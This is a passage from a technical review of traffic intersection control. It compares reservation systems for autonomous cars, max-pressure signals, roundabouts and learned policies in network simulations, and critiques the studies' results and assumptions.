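Levin and his co-authors based their remaining example on this paradox. Drivers choose between an arterial that takes 80 seconds and carries 2,400 cars an hour, and a local road that takes 60 seconds and carries 1,200. The rest of the trip takes another 60 seconds either way, and 1,800 cars an hour want to make it. Where the two roads rejoin, a signal gives the arterial 60 seconds of green and the local road ten. The average wait on the local road is about 26 seconds, so that route takes 146 seconds against 140 by the arterial. Everyone takes the arterial,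 which has room for them. (Levin's text puts the local route at around 170 seconds, more than the listed times add up to, but drivers would make the same choice.)

First-come-first-served reservations remove most of the wait. The local route now takes little more than 120 seconds, so all 1,800 drivers an hour choose it, although it can carry only 1,200. A queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 cars an hour. After one hour, a driver who joins it waits 30 minutes. Drivers still have no reason to switch to the arterial, because the queue delays both routes equally.

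At the intersection where the roads rejoin, cars arrive at a rate below capacity and cross with hardly any delay. Someone who tested only this intersection would conclude that the new control was a success.

The queue grows without limit only if demand stays at 1,800 cars an hour indefinitely, every driver picks the quicker route, and nobody pays a toll or leaves at another time. A two-hour peak would still produce a queue of 1,200 cars. To prevent the queue, the controller has to delay or charge cars from the local road even when no cars are coming along the arterial. This conflicts with most reservation policies, which are designed to use every gap.

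*Improved Traffic Operations through Real-Time Data Collection and Control* (Boyles and Levin, 2016) describes Smith's P₀, an older signal policy that takes route choice into account. P₀ multiplies the delay on an approach by the rate at which the approach can discharge cars. It gives no green to approaches where the product is low, so that short waits do not attract drivers to low-capacity routes. Boyles and Levin adapted P₀ to reservations but could not prove that it would maximise throughput when drivers choose routes over time.

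### When a local gain survives

Light traffic removes some of these problems. If a new controller raises the inflow from 400 to 500 cars an hour and the next intersection can discharge 600, the extra cars get through without a lasting queue. Gregoire and colleagues remark that at low density, even signals that chose phases at random would keep queues under control. In their simulation of a morning peak on a small SUMO network, a signal rule that ignored how many cars each road could hold did about as well as one that allowed for it when the population was 10,000 or 27,000, but did worse at 33,000 and 39,000.

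Changes in progression and route choice can erase a gain even without heavy traffic. The example in which side-road cars book too early has only eight cars. In the example with the endless queue, demand is three quarters of the arterial's capacity.

In heavy traffic, limiting how many cars enter a district can help. A district's total flow rises with the number of cars inside it up to a critical level and then falls. Perimeter control holds cars at the edge of the district to keep the number inside near that level. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs that combine perimeter control with local signal control. If perimeter control works, roads inside the district keep some room, and conditions at an intersection there are closer to the free exit assumed in single-intersection tests. The cars held outside are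 still waiting, though, so a fair test has to count their delay.

The examples are mainly evidence against reservations that serve cars in order of arrival. Boyles and Levin note that reservations can imitate the phases of a signal, so a well-chosen policy can always do at least as well as signals. Levin and colleagues themselves expect large benefits where intersecting roads are similar, as in a downtown grid. In their simulations of Austin networks, reservations did better than signals in some cases and worse in others.

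### Max-pressure control

A more ambitious reply is to design a local rule and prove that it works for the whole network. Max-pressure control, also called backpressure, comes from research on radio networks. Each signal decides alone, using the queues on its own approaches and on the roads they lead to. For cars that want to go from road $l$ to road $m$, it calculates a weight

$$w_{lm} = x_{lm} - \sum_p r_{mp}\,x_{mp}$$

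where $x_{lm}$ is the number of cars on $l$ waiting to enter $m$, $x_{mp}$ the number on $m$ waiting to enter a further road $p$, and $r_{mp}$ the share of cars on $m$ that go on to $p$. The signal multiplies each weight by the rate at which those cars can discharge, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north onto a road where ten are queuing to leave, and eight are waiting to go east onto a road where two are queuing to leave. Each of those roads has only one exit, so the weights are 12 − 10 = 2 and 8 − 2 = 6. If both streams cross the intersection at the same rate, the eastbound cars go first despite their shorter queue.

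Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that this rule keeps the long-run average queue bounded whenever demand is below the most that any controller could handle. Al Asif and colleagues outline the proof, which starts with the sum of the squares of all the queues. Max-pressure picks the phases that minimise an upper bound on this sum's expected growth in the next step. If demand is below that limit, the expected change is at most $k - \varepsilon|X|$, where $|X|$ measures the size of the queues and $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. When queues are long, the second term outweighs the first and the sum shrinks on average, so the long-run average of $|X|$ cannot exceed $k/\varepsilon$.

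A bounded queue can still be long, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the shortest travel times. In a simulation by Al Asif and colleagues of a real network with 33 intersections, a delay-based version of max-pressure cut total travel time by 8.2% when it ran at all of them. Running it at only eight well-chosen intersections, with fixed timings at the rest, cut travel time by 10.4%.

The original proof also makes strong assumptions:

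- Queues take up no space, so a road can always accept another car.
- A car that leaves one queue joins the next immediately, with no driving time between them.
- Every turning movement has its own queue, so a left-turning car never blocks one going straight.
- The shares of cars turning each way have fixed averages that do not respond to the signals.
- Cars arrive at random, with a constant average rate.

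The first assumption rules out spillback and gridlock, and the fourth rules out the paradoxes of Braess and Daganzo, so the theorem can't be used to answer those objections. *C-MP*, a variant by Ahmed, Liu and Gayah (2024), adds coordination by giving extra weight to groups of moving cars, but its proof still assumes unlimited queues. *Throughput Optimal Distributed Traffic Signal Control* (2014) proves a similar result if the traffic state varies independently from one time slot to the next, which is unlikely to hold during a rush hour.

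### Proofs with limited road storage

Gregoire and colleagues show how the original rule fails when roads can fill up. Suppose 40 cars are waiting to enter a road that is full with 20 cars. On the crossing street, five cars are waiting to enter a road that has eight cars on it and room for more. Their version of the rule calculates pressure by subtracting the number of cars on the road ahead from the number waiting, and sets negative results to zero, so the pressures are 20 and 0. The signal gives green to the 40 cars, none of which can move, and keeps the five waiting. In the worst case, the blockage spreads until the network deadlocks.

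They fix this by rescaling the pressure so that every full road exerts the same maximum of 1, whatever its length. A movement into a full road then has no positive weight, so the signal gives green to cars that can move. They prove that a signal under this rule is never idle while some phase could move a car. They do not prove that queues stay bounded when storage is limited, and they recover the original guarantee only as storage grows to infinity.

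Li and Jabari's rule weights cars by position, so a queue near the entrance of the next road counts more heavily against sending cars there. Their model represents spillback and gives roads inside the network limited storage, so only the queues outside the entrances could grow without limit. They prove that these queues stay bounded as long as some policy could serve the demand. The controller needs to know or estimate where cars are along each road and where they will turn. The guarantee doesn't apply to a network that is already gridlocked, because no policy can serve any demand there.

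*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) uses the same framework for a controller that learns to adjust its weights. It assumes that the average arrival rate is constant and that turning shares don't change between signal decisions.

| Work | Road storage | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Varaiya's original theorem | Unlimited | Average queues stay bounded for any demand below the network's limit |
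| Rey and Levin | Unlimited | The same for mixed traffic, if autonomous cars have their own lanes and signal phases |
| Gregoire and colleagues | Limited | No signal stands idle while one of its phases could move a car |
| Li and Jabari | Limited inside the network, unlimited at its entrances | Entrance queues stay bounded for any demand that some policy could serve |

All of these proofs assume that drivers do not change route in response to the control. Levin argues that if they do, no local pressure-based rule can have such a guarantee, with the endless queue before the fork as a counterexample. Neither approach to the signal where the roads rejoin has a queue, so a pressure-based rule gives no reason to hold back traffic on the local road.

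Some later designs direct part of the traffic as well as setting the signals. Al Asif and colleagues describe one that sends the cars it controls towards the shortest queues. Its stability proof assumes that the share of controllable cars at each intersection does not depend on where the controller sends them.

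## Reservation control simulated on whole road networks

Network simulations can show whether such losses occur outside constructed examples. The main tests of reservation control come from the University of Texas at Austin, where the simulated networks grew from four intersections in 2011 to a downtown with 546 in 2015. Reservations usually reduced delay in light traffic. The result in heavy traffic depended on the network, and reservations did far worse than signals on two busy corridors.

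### Four intersections

Hausknecht, Au and Stone (2011), in *Autonomous Intersection Management*, joined four reservation-controlled intersections into a two-by-two grid. A steady stream of 4,500 vehicles an hour entered at one intersection and took either of two routes to leave at the diagonally opposite one. Every 200 seconds, other traffic entered for 100 seconds at 9,000 vehicles an hour. These bursts alternated between the two routes, so a well-informed driver in the steady stream could avoid much of the congestion.

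The program at each intersection published an estimated crossing time for drivers, based on the number of approaching cars, the number following the same path, how long the first of those had been there, and recent crossing times. Hausknecht and colleagues tried five ways of choosing routes, then repeated the experiment with traffic signals. The table gives average delay in seconds.

| How drivers chose routes | Reservations, all cars | Reservations, main stream | Signals, all cars | Signals, main stream |
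|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stream followed estimates that never changed | 69.7 | 133.5 | 86.6 | 60.6 |
| Everyone took the shortest route | 53.3 | 55.1 | 82.7 | 93.3 |
| Only the main stream followed current estimates | 40.5 | 26.9 | 75.2 | 67.4 |
| Everyone followed current estimates | 50.3 | 46.4 | 81.7 | 85.1 |
| Main stream knew when bursts would come | 36.8 | 26.2 | 79.9 | 89.2 |

Reservations cut delay by 36% compared with signals when everyone took the shortest route, and by 46% when only the main stream followed current estimates. The number of cars that finished their trips rose much less, by 2% and 8% respectively. One group, main-stream drivers whose estimates never changed, did worse with reservations. They stayed on a route full of conflicts and lost more than twice as much time as they did with signals.

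Each signal in this experiment added up the waiting time of the cars on each approach and gave green to the approach with the highest total, along with the one opposite. Hausknecht and colleagues intended this as an upper limit on what any real signal could achieve. They don't prove that it is one, and the rule ignores whether the road ahead has room, but it is a much stronger baseline than an untuned fixed-time signal.

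These gains are much smaller than the hundredfold reduction at a single intersection, which Hausknecht and colleagues also cite. Traffic was also heavier in the grid, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the network. Dresner and Stone's heaviest traffic averaged 750 vehicles an hour in each lane. The bursts in the grid arrived on three lanes at 3,000 vehicles an hour per lane, which is more than a lane can discharge even at a signal that never turns red, so no control could have kept delay near zero.

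The same grid produced Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows traffic. Hausknecht and colleagues sent a continuous heavy stream along one side of the grid, with one internal road closed in one direction. Opening that road gave the stream a longer alternative route through all four intersections. The first cars to take it were delayed 38.6 seconds, compared with 52.4 on the direct route, so others followed. The new route conflicted with other traffic at the last intersection, and queues grew until both routes were equally slow. Average delay for all cars rose from 43.3 to 64.9 seconds, and 10% fewer cars finished their trips.

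A final experiment widened the roads into the grid from three lanes to five and raised traffic by two thirds, but left the roads between intersections unchanged. Average delay reached 264 seconds, even with reservations at every intersection. It fell to 163 seconds when the intersections could reverse a lane whenever demand in one direction was at least 1.5 times demand in the other. The bottleneck was the road space between intersections, which a better reservation system can't increase.

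### Austin and Houston with very few cars

Carlino, Depinet and colleagues (2012) moved from a grid to real street maps in *Approximately Orchestrated Routing and Transportation Analyzer*. Their simulator, AORTA, builds a road network from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. They simulated an hour of traffic in a 9 by 11 km area of Austin and a 15 by 13 km area of Houston, with the same kind of control at every intersection. The average delay at an intersection was under one second with reservations, 7 seconds in Austin and 8 seconds in Houston with stop signs, and 16 or 17 seconds with signals.

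The traffic was extremely light, with one new car setting out each second from a random place to a random destination. With reservations, the number of moving cars in Austin levelled off at about 400, or four per square kilometre. By comparison, Dresner and Stone had sent up to 2.5 cars a second into a single intersection. On streets this empty, red lights mostly stop cars when there is no cross traffic, which would explain why even stop signs caused less than half the delay of signals.

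The signals were also poorly timed. AORTA timed them by starting from an arbitrarily chosen major road and working outwards, estimating when cars would reach each successive intersection. Carlino and colleagues call this method far from optimal.

A third problem was that cars couldn't change lanes. A driver who needed the next lane had to loop around nearby streets to enter it, and these loops often caused gridlock. Gridlock formed in part of Austin in the run with signals, and in part of Houston in the runs with signals and with stop signs. Some of the measured advantage of reservations therefore comes from the simulator's lack of lane changing.

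One simplification in AORTA reduced the capacity of reservation control, though with so few cars the loss would hardly have mattered. If the paths of two turns touched anywhere, AORTA never let cars make them at the same time, so cars could not pass close to each other as they do under the tile system. Carlino (2013), in *Approximately Orchestrated Routing and Transportation Analyzer*, a thesis on the same simulator, explains that the tile system took too much computation to run at thousands of intersections on one machine. Real intersections also have awkward shapes that are hard to divide into a grid.

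Carlino and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to demonstrate AORTA and warned that the results would change with traffic levels and signal settings. The experiment shows that reservations avoid pointless waiting on empty streets, but it provides very little evidence about rush hour.

### Replacing tiles with capacities

A rush-hour test needs dynamic traffic assignment, which simulates the whole city many times. Boyles, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Transit Demand and Routing after Autonomous Vehicle Availability*, made this feasible with the conflict-region model. It divides an intersection into a few large regions, four for an ordinary crossroads. Each region can accept a limited number of vehicles per time step, and the program doesn't track their positions within it.

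In each step, the program does the following:

1. It lists the cars at the front of their lanes and sorts them by the time of their request.
2. It finds the first car on the list for which every region on its path has capacity left and the road beyond has room.
3. It moves that car, subtracts it from the capacity of those regions, and adds the car behind it to the list.
4. It repeats this until no car can move.

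Suppose each region can take 3,600 vehicles an hour, or ten in a ten-second step. Six northbound and six westbound cars need to cross, and both streams pass through the north-east region. The ten cars with the earliest requests go and the other two wait. The tile system would instead check whether each pair of paths collided.

With this model, one simulation of downtown Austin with about 62,800 vehicles took 18.5 seconds on a desktop computer. Fifty rounds of route adjustment took about 15 minutes.

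Boyles and colleagues checked the model against Fajardo's detailed simulation of a single intersection. The model predicted no delay in two cases where the simulation had found delays of 0.67 and 0.69 seconds. But even the busiest region in these cases received only 2,800 vehicles an hour, below its capacity of 3,600. The researchers found no published delays for heavier traffic, so the model's behaviour at overloaded intersections, on which the most striking network results depend, remained unchecked.

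Boyles and colleagues also assumed that autonomous cars react in 0.5 seconds and human drivers in one second, so autonomous cars can follow more closely. In their model, the capacity of a lane is

$$Q = \frac{v}{v\tau + \ell}$$

where $v$ is the speed in free-flowing traffic, $\tau$ the average reaction time of the cars on the road and $\ell$ the length of a car. At 15 m/s with cars 5 m long, a reaction time of one second gives 2,700 cars an hour and half a second gives 4,320. The assumption alone raises capacity by 60%, and by more at higher speeds. It applies at signals as well as under reservations, so a fair test of reservations has to compare them with signals that serve the same autonomous cars.

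### Two corridors

This comparison uses Patel's 2019 thesis, *Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, which includes the network results from the 2015 collection. The smaller corridor network surrounds the intersection of Lamar Boulevard and 38th Street in Austin and has five signals and 16,284 vehicles over four hours at full demand. The larger one follows Congress Avenue and has 25 signals and 64,667 vehicles. Drivers have no alternative routes in either network. The table gives the total travel time of all vehicles, in hours.

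| Network and demand | Signals, human drivers | Signals, all cars autonomous | Reservations, all cars autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th, 50% | 422 | 237 | 158 |
| Lamar and 38th, 75% | 2,567 | 373 | 2,213 |
| Lamar and 38th, 85% | 3,890 | 477 | 4,473 |
| Lamar and 38th, 100% | 7,043 | 527 | 8,679 |
| Congress Avenue, 50% | 1,366 | 1,220 | 822 |
| Congress Avenue, 75% | 4,306 | 1,957 | 1,545 |
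| Congress Avenue, 85% | 8,977 | 2,956 | 2,934 |
| Congress Avenue, 100% | 21,484 | 4,038 | 8,674 |

Shorter headways account for the difference between the first two columns of results. At Lamar and 38th, they cut travel time by 44% at half demand and by 93% at full demand. Most of this gain came from making the first half of the cars autonomous, which at 85% demand cut total time from 3,890 to 505 hours. Making the other half autonomous saved only another 28 hours.

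The difference between the last two columns comes from the intersection control. At half demand, reservations cut travel time at Lamar and 38th by a third. At full demand, they raised the average trip time from 1.9 minutes to 32 minutes, longer than for human drivers with signals.

Patel blames too much capacity for side roads, spillback between closely spaced intersections and perhaps the loss of progression on 38th Street, all of which are familiar from theory. Patel did not test these causes separately, but they fit the pattern because each gets worse as traffic grows.

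Patel's text and table contradict each other on Congress Avenue. Patel writes that reservations reduced travel times at every level of demand, and attributes this to signals that weren't timed for progression. In the table, reservations more than double the total time at full demand, from 4,038 to 8,674 hours. This figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because the advantage of reservations shrinks steadily as demand rises toward that level, from 33% at half demand to 21% and then less than 1%. A later passage of the thesis also mentions the problem at higher demands. Reservations at full demand do improve on human drivers at signals, but the whole improvement comes from shorter headways.

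On Interstate 35, replacing ordinary merging at the ramps with reservations raised total time at full demand from 9,063 to 30,211 hours. Merging cars had never had to wait for a green light, so there was little delay for reservations to remove. On US 290, where signals control most of the access, reservations reduced total time by about 9%.

All the corridor signals ran on fixed timings. Boyles and colleagues call for a comparison with adaptive signals, which respond to traffic as reservations do. Compared with adaptive signals, reservations would probably show even larger losses at high demand, and some of their gains at low demand would shrink.

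### Downtown Austin

Reservations performed best in downtown Austin, where the network includes a street grid, several arterials and part of Interstate 35, and drivers could choose among many routes. At full demand, human drivers spent 18,040 hours travelling with traffic signals. Autonomous cars spent 8,825 hours with the same signals and 3,984 with reservations.

Boyles and colleagues report a 78% reduction from the two technologies together. Shorter headways accounted for 9,216 hours, about two thirds of the total saving, and reservations for the other third. This split depends on the order in which the technologies were added, because no run combined reservations with human-like headways. With autonomous cars in both runs, reservations alone gave a 55% reduction.

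Patel suggests that drivers downtown could avoid congested intersections, while those at Lamar and 38th had no other route. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of route choice hard to predict, because an extra route raised everybody's delay in the two-by-two grid, while extra routes may have prevented a collapse in downtown Austin.

In a separate experiment on the same network, Boyles and colleagues let human drivers use reservations too, with a larger area set aside for each driver. When few cars were autonomous, total travel time was much higher than with signals. Reservations outperformed signals only when around 80% of cars were autonomous, and Boyles and colleagues expect this threshold to vary with the shape of the network.

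### The order in which cars go

The trouble seems to come more from the first-come, first-served rule than from reservations themselves. Boyles and colleagues studied this on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 intersections and 28,836 vehicles. Replacing the rule with auctions, in which cars bid to go first, cut average travel time by more than eight minutes.

The bidding itself contributed little, since a purely random order produced similar savings. On one road that Boyles and colleagues examined closely, the average queue was 58 cars under first come, first served and 30 with auctions. Their explanation is that under first come, first served, cars that had to wait in one step have the earliest requests in the next, so priority alternates between two competing approaches even if one has a far longer queue. In an auction or a lottery, the car behind one that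 leaves has a fresh chance of going next, so a long queue can send several cars in a row.

Carlino found related results in AORTA, which by then simulated lane changing, on maps of Austin, Baton Rouge, San Francisco and Seattle. Between 10,000 and 15,000 cars set out per hour for three hours. By default, the simulator assigned stop signs, signals or reservations to intersections according to the size of the roads. First come, first served was the slowest ordering in San Francisco and Seattle. In all four cities, the best orderings favoured cars heading for roads with free space and cars leaving crowded roads, regardless of what their drivers were willing to pay. At reservation intersections, these orderings also favoured cars that could cross at the same time as those already accepted.

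This is close to the reasoning behind max-pressure signals. It suggests that a city's reservation system should account for the queues around each intersection, as a good signal does. The evidence is rough, though. Carlino calls the uniform distribution of trips "extremely unrealistic", and software faults left only three usable runs for Austin.

### Mixing signals and reservations

If reservations suit some intersections better than others, a city could convert only those. Patel searched for the best set to convert among the 174 intersections with signals in downtown Austin, assuming every car was autonomous. A genetic algorithm started from 100 random sets, simulated each one, combined the better ones and occasionally made random changes. The 100 rounds took 2,600 simulations of the whole network.

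Total travel time was 6,443 hours with signals at all 174 intersections and 4,560 hours with reservations at all of them. Layouts with reservations at slightly under 40% of the intersections had lower total travel times than the layout with reservations everywhere. When the number of reservation intersections was not fixed in advance, the algorithm produced a layout with reservations at 86% of intersections and a total of 4,229 hours, 7% less than with reservations everywhere. Layouts restricted to 80% had slightly lower totals, so the search had not found the optimum.

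These totals differ from the earlier ones for downtown Austin (8,825 hours with signals and 3,984 with reservations), although the network and demand are practically the same. This may be because the earlier experiment used one kind of control throughout the network, while the later one changed only the 174 intersections with signals. The discrepancy greatly changes the estimated saving from reservations, which is 55% in the earlier experiment and 29% in the later one.

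A faster method worked almost as well as the genetic algorithm. Patel took the traffic flows from a simulation of the whole network and used them to simulate each intersection separately, once with signals and once with reservations. The 174 pairs of simulations took less than 20 minutes. When the intersections that gained most in these simulations were converted first, the network performed better with just over 40% of intersections converted than with all of them converted. Single-intersection tests can therefore be useful for deciding where to install a new control, provided that a network model is used to supply the traffic and then to check the result.

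Simple rules of thumb for choosing intersections did not work. Patel fitted a formula to predict the local gain from features such as signal cycle length and the number of turning cars. It explained 75% of the variation among intersections in Dallas, but when Patel used it to choose intersections in Austin, the layouts were worse than random ones. A formula fitted to Austin's own data did no better.

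The best layouts placed reservations in unbroken chains along busy streets. These included parts of Lamar Boulevard and Congress Avenue, two of the streets where reservations had failed at full demand in the corridor tests. Patel thinks a chain lets cars keep moving from one intersection to the next, much like coordinated signals. Of the 35 intersections in the best layout for 20%, all but one were also in the best layout for 40%, so a city could convert intersections in stages with little need to undo earlier work.

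### Rhythmic control on grids

A more radical alternative to first come, first served is to fix the timing for the whole network in advance. *Rhythmic Control of Automated Traffic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this on a grid of one-way streets. Moving slots, called virtual platoons, travel along every street at constant speed, whether or not they contain cars. A car waits at the edge of the grid for a place in a slot and changes to another slot when it turns.

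Suppose the blocks are 150 m long and the slots move at 15 m/s, so a slot travels one block in ten seconds. Slots enter the east–west streets at 0, 10 and 20 seconds and the north–south streets at 5, 15 and 25. Because the travel time for a block equals the interval between slots, slots from the two directions reach every crossing five seconds apart. Slots up to 75 m long take at most five seconds to pass, so they never meet. The same argument works for any interval that divides evenly into the travel time for a block.

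The rhythm already rules out collisions, so the central program only has to decide when each car enters and which slots it uses. Lin and colleagues solved this for 2,000 vehicles in 0.3 seconds on an ordinary computer. An earlier method they cite, which optimises the order of cars at one intersection, could handle only about 30 in real time. In their simulations, delays were negligible and throughput was higher.

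Under this method, cars that can't get a slot wait in extra lanes at the entrances, so a comparison has to include that time. Its one-way streets also lengthen trips. If all trips are equally common, the average distance is 37% longer than on two-way streets in a four-by-four grid, 13.5% in a ten-by-ten grid and 8% in a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. Measuring delay against free driving on the same route would miss this extra distance. The basic version gives both directions equal time at every crossing, even if one street is much busier, but Lin and colleagues describe extensions for uneven demand and blocks of different lengths.

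Rhythmic control requires every car to be automated and to accept a route from the central program. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) considers a less intrusive option, in which drivers choose their own routes but scheduling at autonomous intersections influences their choice. The aim is to spread traffic better across the network without charging drivers.

### Roundabouts as a comparison

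Signal-free control doesn't require automation. In *Slower but Faster*, Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026) used SUMO to compared roundabouts with four kinds of signal, using ordinary vehicles on a four-by-four grid. They also tested an irregular version of the grid, with some diagonal streets and some intersections that didn't have four arms. Demand started at 1,472 vehicles an hour and rose to three times that level, with surges in alternate ten-minute periods. Their main measure of delay included the time cars spent waiting to enter the network when it was full.

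On the regular grid, delay was lowest in every test when all 16 intersections were roundabouts. Converting only the most central intersection to a roundabout reduced delay by 2 to 3% compared with actuated signals, which extend a green light while cars keep arriving. Cars averaged the same speed with roundabouts and a speed limit of about 40 km/h as with actuated signals and a limit of 50 km/h.

On the irregular grid, the roundabouts broke down abruptly when average demand reached about 3.1 times the starting level. Beyond that point, signals that responded to local queues had the lowest delay. Dailisan and colleagues switched off rerouting and used the same origins and destinations in both grids, so the difference came from the street layout and the routes it imposed. They also cite a corridor in Pisa where replacing signals with a series of roundabouts unexpectedly increased congestion.

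Roundabouts are a useful baseline for reservation control because they also remove pointless waiting at red lights, and they work with today's cars. None of the studies by Hausknecht and colleagues, Carlino and colleagues, or Patel included them. Roundabouts might provide, without communication between cars and intersections, some of the benefit these studies found in light traffic.

The breakdown on the irregular grid is also relevant to larger simulations. Rimoldi and colleagues list studies that simulate traffic control in parts of Changsha, Skopje, Bologna, Lausanne and Barcelona, the largest with 79,143 vehicles. They object that all of these simulations either treat every intersection as having four arms or do not regulate traffic at the intersections.

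## Learned driving policies: connected networks and thousands of separate intersections

Reservation systems follow rules that people wrote. A program trained by reinforcement learning instead develops its own policy, a rule that turns what a vehicle observes into what it does next. Researchers have tested learned policies on multiple intersections in two ways. Some simulate a small connected network, where cars drive from one intersection to the next. Others simulate thousands of separate intersections, one at a time.

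### Fourteen connected intersections

In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a SUMO model of 14 connected intersections in Colorado Springs. They switched off the traffic lights at two, four, six, eight or ten intersections and let autonomous cars regulate the traffic there. The other intersections kept their signals, and human drivers shared the whole network with the autonomous cars.

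An autonomous car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, as the simulated humans do, until it is 30 m from an intersection without signals. From there, the learned policy chooses between stop and go at every time step. The policy receives the number of cars queuing in each direction, their average waiting time, and which directions have cars inside the intersection. If the policy chooses go, the car accelerates as hard as it can. If it chooses stop, the car brakes at a rate of $v^2/2d$, where $v$ is its speed and $d$ is its distance to the intersection, so a car travelling at 10 m/s and 25 m away brakes at 2 m/s². When an autonomous car at the front of a lane stops, the human drivers behind it have to stop too, as they would at a red light.

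During training, a car that chose to go earned points in proportion to the average wait in its own direction. A car that chose to stop lost the same amount, and the penalty for a conflict inside the intersection was one point. All the cars shared one policy. Neither the observations nor the points cover the road beyond the intersection, so the policy can send cars towards a road that is already full. But because the network is connected, the simulation includes the resulting spillback.

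Liu and colleagues trained policies for penetration rates from 40% to 80%. They tested each policy in 100 runs of 1,000 seconds and measured the second half of each run. The table gives the average wait in seconds for three of the five rates.

| Intersections without signals | 40% autonomous | 50% autonomous | 80% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 6.17 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| 2 | 5.89 | 5.86 | 5.76 |
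| 4 | 6.90 | 6.63 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 7.92 | 6.31 |
| 8 | 5.74 | 6.11 | 5.09 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 7.02 | 5.95 |

The main result is the drop from 6.17 to 5.09 seconds, which is 17.5%, though Liu and colleagues give it as 20%. The number of cars that finished their trips in 500 seconds rose from 454 to 493.

This was the best of 25 combinations of layout and penetration rate, and many of the others did much worse. At 50% penetration, three of the five layouts had longer waits than signals alone, by up to 28%. With six intersections converted, waits were longer than the baseline even at 80%. Liu and colleagues suspect the shape of the network, the routes and a poor choice of intersections to convert. Luck in training could also have contributed. Running one trained policy 100 times shows how it performs under random variation in traffic, but not whether training again would produce an equally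 good policy.

The gains were also uneven within the network. In the best combination, the average wait at intersection 6 fell from 5.10 to 0.08 seconds, a 98% reduction that would look impressive in a study of that intersection alone. At intersection 7, the average wait rose from 12.89 to 15.76 seconds. Only 99 cars crossed intersection 6 in the 500 seconds, against 432 at intersection 7. Multiplying the changes by those counts gives about 500 seconds less waiting at intersection 6 and 1,240 seconds more at intersection 7.

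The baseline figure of 6.17 seconds equals the unweighted average of the 14 intersections, so one that 39 cars crossed counts as much as one that 515 crossed. If the intersections are weighted by traffic, the best combination lowers the average from about 7.7 to 6.4 seconds, again about 17%. At 50%, however, the weighting moves the layout with eight converted intersections from slightly better than signals to slightly worse.

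In the best combination, 9% more cars finished their trips, but total crossings at the 14 intersections fell by about 5%, and the three busiest intersections all handled fewer cars than before. Short trips may have got through at the expense of long ones. Checking this would require travel times for whole trips, because the average wait includes only the time that cars stand still within 30 m of an intersection. At 7.5 m per queued car, only four cars fit in that stretch of a lane, so the fifth car's wait doesn't count until it moves up.

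### Changing where the traffic goes

The results also depend on demand. *Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same network, with two intersections converted and 12 controlled by signals. It tested eight demand patterns, such as one with 70% of traffic travelling between north and west, at four penetration rates from 25% to 100%.

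Signals at all 14 intersections gave the shorter wait in 28 of the 32 cases. With most traffic between north and west, for example, the average wait was 11.1 seconds with signals everywhere and between 12.5 and 17.8 seconds with two intersections converted. These results, from Fan and colleagues' own table, count against their conclusion that this kind of control remains "highly feasible" when demand changes. Liu and colleagues also converted two intersections and outperformed the signals at 40%, 50% and 80% penetration, but that modest gain probably depended on the traffic they simulated.

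The pattern of demand also affected waiting times more than the type of intersection control did. With signals everywhere, the average wait ranged from 2.4 seconds when traffic was spread evenly over all directions to 12.7 seconds when most of it ran east–west. Fan and colleagues suggest adjusting the main directions of travel to relieve congestion, but a city has little power to do that because those directions depend on where people live and work.

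### Collisions in the signalised baseline

*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) reports collision rates on the 14-intersection network with 7,897 vehicles. The rate is the number of vehicles that collided at least once divided by the number that departed. The middle column shows the baseline with signals, and the last column covers five layouts with 4 to 12 intersections converted.

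| Autonomous vehicles | Vehicles that collided, signals | Vehicles that collided, learned control |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.89% | 1.48–3.14% |
| 40% | 4.43% | 0.67–3.39% |
| 60% | 3.92% | 0.63–2.48% |
| 80% | 2.82% | 0.59–1.06% |

Fan concludes that autonomous cars regulate intersections much more safely than conventional signals do, but the baseline collision rates are far too high to be realistic. At those rates, someone who drives to work and back 250 days a year, or 500 trips, would have between 14 and 34 collisions a year.

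A rough comparison with real crash data leads to the same conclusion. Fan cites more than 2.7 million traffic injuries a year in the United States. Americans drive about 3.26 trillion miles a year, according to federal figures in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024). That is about 0.8 injuries per million miles, or 1.7 per million trips if a trip across the network is two miles long. Many crashes injure nobody. If ten vehicles collide for every injury, the real rate is about 17 vehicles per million trips, compared with 28,000 to 69,000 in the simulated baseline. The trip length and the factor of ten are guesses, but no plausible values would close a gap of more than a thousandfold.

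The simulated signals therefore don't represent real ones. At most, the comparison shows that fewer cars collide under the learned policies than under signals in this simulation, not that learned control is safer than a city's existing signals. Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.59%, would mean about three collisions a year for the same commuter.

The source of the collisions is unclear. The Intelligent Driver Model prevents rear-end collisions between cars that use it, so the collisions may come from turning, merging or lane changes. The baseline collision rate also falls by more than half as the share of autonomous cars rises, which is odd when traffic signals control the right of way.

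Fan's other experiments also produced puzzling results. Reducing the number of vehicles to 5,911 lowered the collision rate in most cases but raised it in seven of 20. With ten intersections converted, replacing every left turn with a straight movement raised the rate at every penetration level, although it should remove one of the main sources of conflict. Until someone explains the collisions, the model's waiting times are also doubtful, because a crashed car affects the queue behind it whether the program stops, moves or deletes it.

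### Fairness and routing on 18 intersections

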